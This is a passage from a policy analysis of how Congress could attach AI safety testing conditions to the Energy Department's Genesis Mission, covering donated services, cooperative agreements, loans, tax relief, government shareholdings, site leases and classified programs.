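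Some contributions made through the consortium may never become federal money. TechWerx, an outside body, administers the consortium for the Department of Energy, and RTI International, a nonprofit research institute, manages TechWerx under a partnership agreement. If a company gives computing credits to a university team through the consortium, a spending condition on the department's funds might not apply to those credits.

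### May the government accept free services?

The Antideficiency Act bars federal officials from accepting voluntary services, except in emergencies that threaten life or property. Congress wrote the ban in the 19th century because people who had worked for agencies without pay later asked Congress to pay them. GAO therefore reads it narrowly and allows a company to work for free if it agrees in writing beforehand never to claim payment.

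A second rule bars agencies from adding to their appropriations with outside money unless a statute allows it. Without that rule, an agency could use gifts to run a program that Congress had refused to fund. The Energy Department's founding act lets the Secretary accept gifts of property, which would cover a donated server. Access to a model on a company's own computers looks more like a service, so the gift law is a weaker basis for accepting it.

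The law on cooperative research and development agreements gives the department a better basis. It allows federal laboratories to accept staff, services and equipment from a partner and to provide their own in return, but not to pay the partner. ExecutiveGov lists these agreements, along with partnership intermediaries and consortia, among the Mission's main legal tools.

The Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) include a "bridge agreement", marked "No Funds Exchanged", that relies on this law. The company estimates the value of its contribution, and the department pays the laboratory directly for the laboratory's share.

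Donations under such agreements are probably lawful. Help that a company gives directly to headquarters staff, or to another agency in the Mission, is more legally doubtful because each agency needs its own authority to accept it. Several donors also develop models that the government tests. Congress could bar a donor from paying for, staffing or advising any evaluation of its own models.

### Conditions on data, facilities and staff time

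The sample condition's limit on federal funds would apply if laboratory employees trained a model on donated chips, because the department pays the employees. It might not apply if a company's engineers trained the model on the company's computers and the laboratory only supplied the data.

The department's template for data use agreements already contains some safety terms. Before anyone releases a model that could help design pathogens, make chemical weapons or attack critical infrastructure, the laboratory and its partner must try to provoke harmful behavior in it and complete a safety assessment. They must also keep logs that would support a safety audit.

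These terms go further than anything Congress has required of the Mission, but they have large gaps:

- The partners test their own model, and nobody outside the project has to approve the result.
- The safety review applies to release and external use, so a laboratory could connect a model to its own equipment without one.
- The partners report security incidents to each other. The template doesn't require them to tell CAISI or Congress.
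- Teams do not have to use the template, and the department offers a version of the bridge agreement without the data terms.

The department's funding template has another optional safeguard, a requirement to show that people can interpret and control the finished model. The requirement is in brackets, so negotiators can leave it out.

Congress could make safety terms mandatory by regulating the resources instead of the dollars:

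> No official or contractor of the Department of Energy may provide non-public data, computing time, laboratory space or staff time to train or deploy a covered model, or accept donated services for that purpose, unless the evaluator has certified that step. This section applies whether or not federal money pays for the work.

This clause belongs in an authorization act because it does not depend on any appropriation. A rider could partly achieve the same result by barring the use of funds to sign or administer an agreement that lacks these terms.

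The clause would affect donors directly because their most advanced models would probably exceed the computing threshold. It would not necessarily drive them away, since OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed in 2024 to let CAISI's predecessor test their models, and a certificate would add consequences to a process they already know.

Drafters also need to name the right kind of agreement. The template describes a Genesis award as something other than a contract, grant, cooperative agreement or loan. A condition limited to grants and cooperative agreements, like section 305 of H.R. 9022, would miss awards made under it.

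### Reconciliation money and older balances

Section 50404 of the 2025 reconciliation act provided $150 million to prepare the Energy Department's scientific data for AI and start work on "self-improving" models for science and engineering. The models must go to researchers through the American Science Cloud, according to ETO AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 50404*. The department first planned its public-private consortium under this section, according to eCALS's *DOE releases request for information on transformational AI models*.

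The section, as reproduced on CustomsMobile, made the $150 million available through September 30, 2026, so the department can no longer make new awards with it. The act's $115 million for AI at the nuclear weapons agency is available until September 2029, so a fiscal 2027 rider that covers money from other acts could still apply to most new uses of it.

A reconciliation act can pass the Senate by simple majority and bypasses the annual appropriations bills, so the subcommittees that write those bills had no chance to add their usual terms. Senate rules exclude provisions that have little to do with the budget, but drafters can attach conditions to the money itself. If Congress funds AI through reconciliation again, a safety condition would have to be in that bill from the start.

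A spending condition can cover balances from earlier annual acts with the "prior Acts" wording that H.R. 9022 already uses elsewhere. New terms normally come too late for signed awards, but the Genesis template is unusually flexible. Either side can end the agreement without cause on 30 days' notice, and the department can refuse to pay any money it has not yet disbursed.

The template also requires a review after six months to decide whether a project continues. For awards that began in July 2026, that review would fall around January 2027. Congress could direct the department to include a safety test in that decision without breaking any contract.

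### Loans, tax relief, shares and land

A July 2025 executive order told the Commerce Secretary to start a program of financial support for large data centers. It suggested loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy a project's output. AI Now Institute's *Reassert Congressional Authority over White House AI Executive Order Overreach* argues that Congress can require such a program to go through the appropriations process and then set conditions. That would cover most of these forms of support but not tax incentives, which reduce what a company owes in taxes without any appropriation.

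Loans need special wording because an appropriation for a federal loan covers only its expected cost to the government, not the amount lent. If officials expect to lose 3 percent on a $1 billion loan, Congress provides $30 million. Some Energy Department borrowers pay that cost themselves, so there is no appropriation to put a condition on. A ban on signing loans without a certificate works in either case, and H.R. 9022 uses that form for some advanced reactor loans.

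The borrower may not be an AI company. In November 2025 the Department of Energy lent $1 billion to Constellation, a power company, to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island. Microsoft has agreed to buy the electricity for its data centers. The contents list in U.S. Congress' *Public Law 119–21* (2025), the reconciliation act, puts the AI section next to one on "energy dominance financing". A safety condition on energy loans would bind the utility but not the company training the models, which would have no loan agreement with the government.

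Tax relief is probably the largest federal support for AI. The 2025 act permanently restored full first-year deductions for new equipment, including servers. A profitable company that buys $100 billion of servers can deduct all of it immediately instead of about $20 billion, which postpones roughly $17 billion in tax at the 21 percent corporate rate. Only a change in tax law could make that benefit depend on safety testing, and the tax committees would write that change.

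A spending condition can miss government shareholdings, which last after the money is spent. The Commerce Department's stake in Intel gives the government little influence, because the department agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. In 2025 the Energy Department obtained 5 percent stakes in a lithium company and its mining project while renegotiating a loan. If an agency took shares in an AI developer in the same way, a spending condition passed later would have no payments left to restrict. The government would also profit from the growth of a company whose models it tested. Congress could require agencies to get its approval before taking such shares, and it could set rules for how agencies vote them.

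Leases bring money in, so a limit on spending is poorly suited to controlling them. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for private data centers. President Biden's January 2025 order on leasing federal sites had called for evaluating the national security implications of models developed there, but Trump revoked it that July. A rider could stop officials from signing a lease that doesn't require such evaluations. Once they had signed, the company could hold the site for decades, and imposing new terms could lead to a claim for breach of contract.

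### Unpaid testing and classified work

CAISI doesn't pay AI developers under its agreements with them, so Congress has no money to withhold from a developer that refuses a test. Congress could cut only CAISI's own funding, which would reduce testing. A bill from Rep. Lieu's office begins with a section on CAISI, in a title on standards, testing and evaluation. A statute like that could make voluntary access mandatory. A procurement rule could also bar agencies from buying advanced models whose developers refuse testing.

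Classified programs depend on appropriations, and a public rider can cover them, but checking compliance is difficult. Gil told a House hearing in December 2025 that some Genesis models will be classified, FedScoop reported. Agencies are also contributing their own data, computers and facilities, according to MeriTalk, and the Pentagon and the nuclear weapons agency plan to use AI agents in designing and certifying weapons components.

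The military's share is growing. According to Skinner, writing for the nonprofit SSTI, the Pentagon said it was on track to commit over $200 million to Genesis challenges in fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027. One project, a biosecurity computing center with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, would grow from $30 million to $150 million.

The annual intelligence authorization act gives Congress a strong way to control intelligence agencies' programs. The National Security Act lets them spend appropriated money on an intelligence activity only if Congress has specifically authorized it, so the intelligence committees can refuse or limit a program even after appropriators have funded it. Their classified annex can also describe a system that a public rider could not name. The evaluators would need security clearances, and the results would go to committee members who could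 not discuss them publicly.

### What would a company lose by refusing?

Federal AI awards are tiny beside the largest companies' own budgets. In October, Fortune put planned capital spending for 2026 at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. Amazon's figure includes warehouses and other property, but its spending rate gives a sense of scale:

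| Sum | Amount | Time Amazon takes to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| Section 50404 | $150 million | 6 hours |
| March 2026 call for Genesis research | $293 million | 12 hours |
| Company pledges to the Genesis Mission | $2.5 billion | 4 days |
| All agencies' commitments to the Genesis Mission | More than $5 billion | More than 8 days |

A company of this size could refuse a federal award with little effect on its finances. A condition tied only to dollars would therefore bind the companies building the most powerful models much less tightly than universities, startups and the national laboratories, for which losing an award would matter.

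The government has more influence through things companies cannot buy elsewhere, and classified knowledge is the clearest case. A developer cannot fully test whether its model helps with nuclear weapons design, because the information needed to judge the answers is secret. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration on this problem and built a filter to detect dangerous nuclear questions. A company that refused federal conditions could lose that help, but the public would also lose the safety benefit.

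The laboratories' unpublished data and experimental facilities are also hard to replace, and companies seem to want them. By December 2025, 24 organizations, including Elon Musk's xAI, had signed collaboration agreements, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*. Wilkinson reported that companies were the largest group in the first 278 Genesis teams, although the department required private partners only for large teams.

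Under one option in the data use template, a company receives a free, irrevocable, worldwide license to the project's AI work for deploying the models in the United States. The department also mostly keeps the unpublished material inside the government for two years after the project ends. Partners need written approval to give foreign-controlled entities access, so the department already conditions access for security reasons. Congress could make the license depend on a safety certificate, but only before the department signs, because the department cannot withdraw an irrevocable license after a failed test.

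Offering developers land and electricity gives the government less leverage. A federal site with a good electricity supply could save a developer time, but the largest companies can build on private land and sign their own power contracts.

Procurement matters more than its dollar value suggests. Anthropic received a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million and later sought assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web reported that a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026 and that Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

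In that dispute, the company wanted limits and the executive branch used its buying power to resist them. Congress cannot assume that officials will use federal leverage for safety, so it would have to write the terms into law. Companies have leverage too, because the Genesis template also lets them leave on 30 days' notice and take their computing with them. That gives officials who depend on the pledges a reason to oppose strict terms. Congress could reduce that dependence by paying for more of the Mission's computing itself, which would also let a spending condition cover more of the work.
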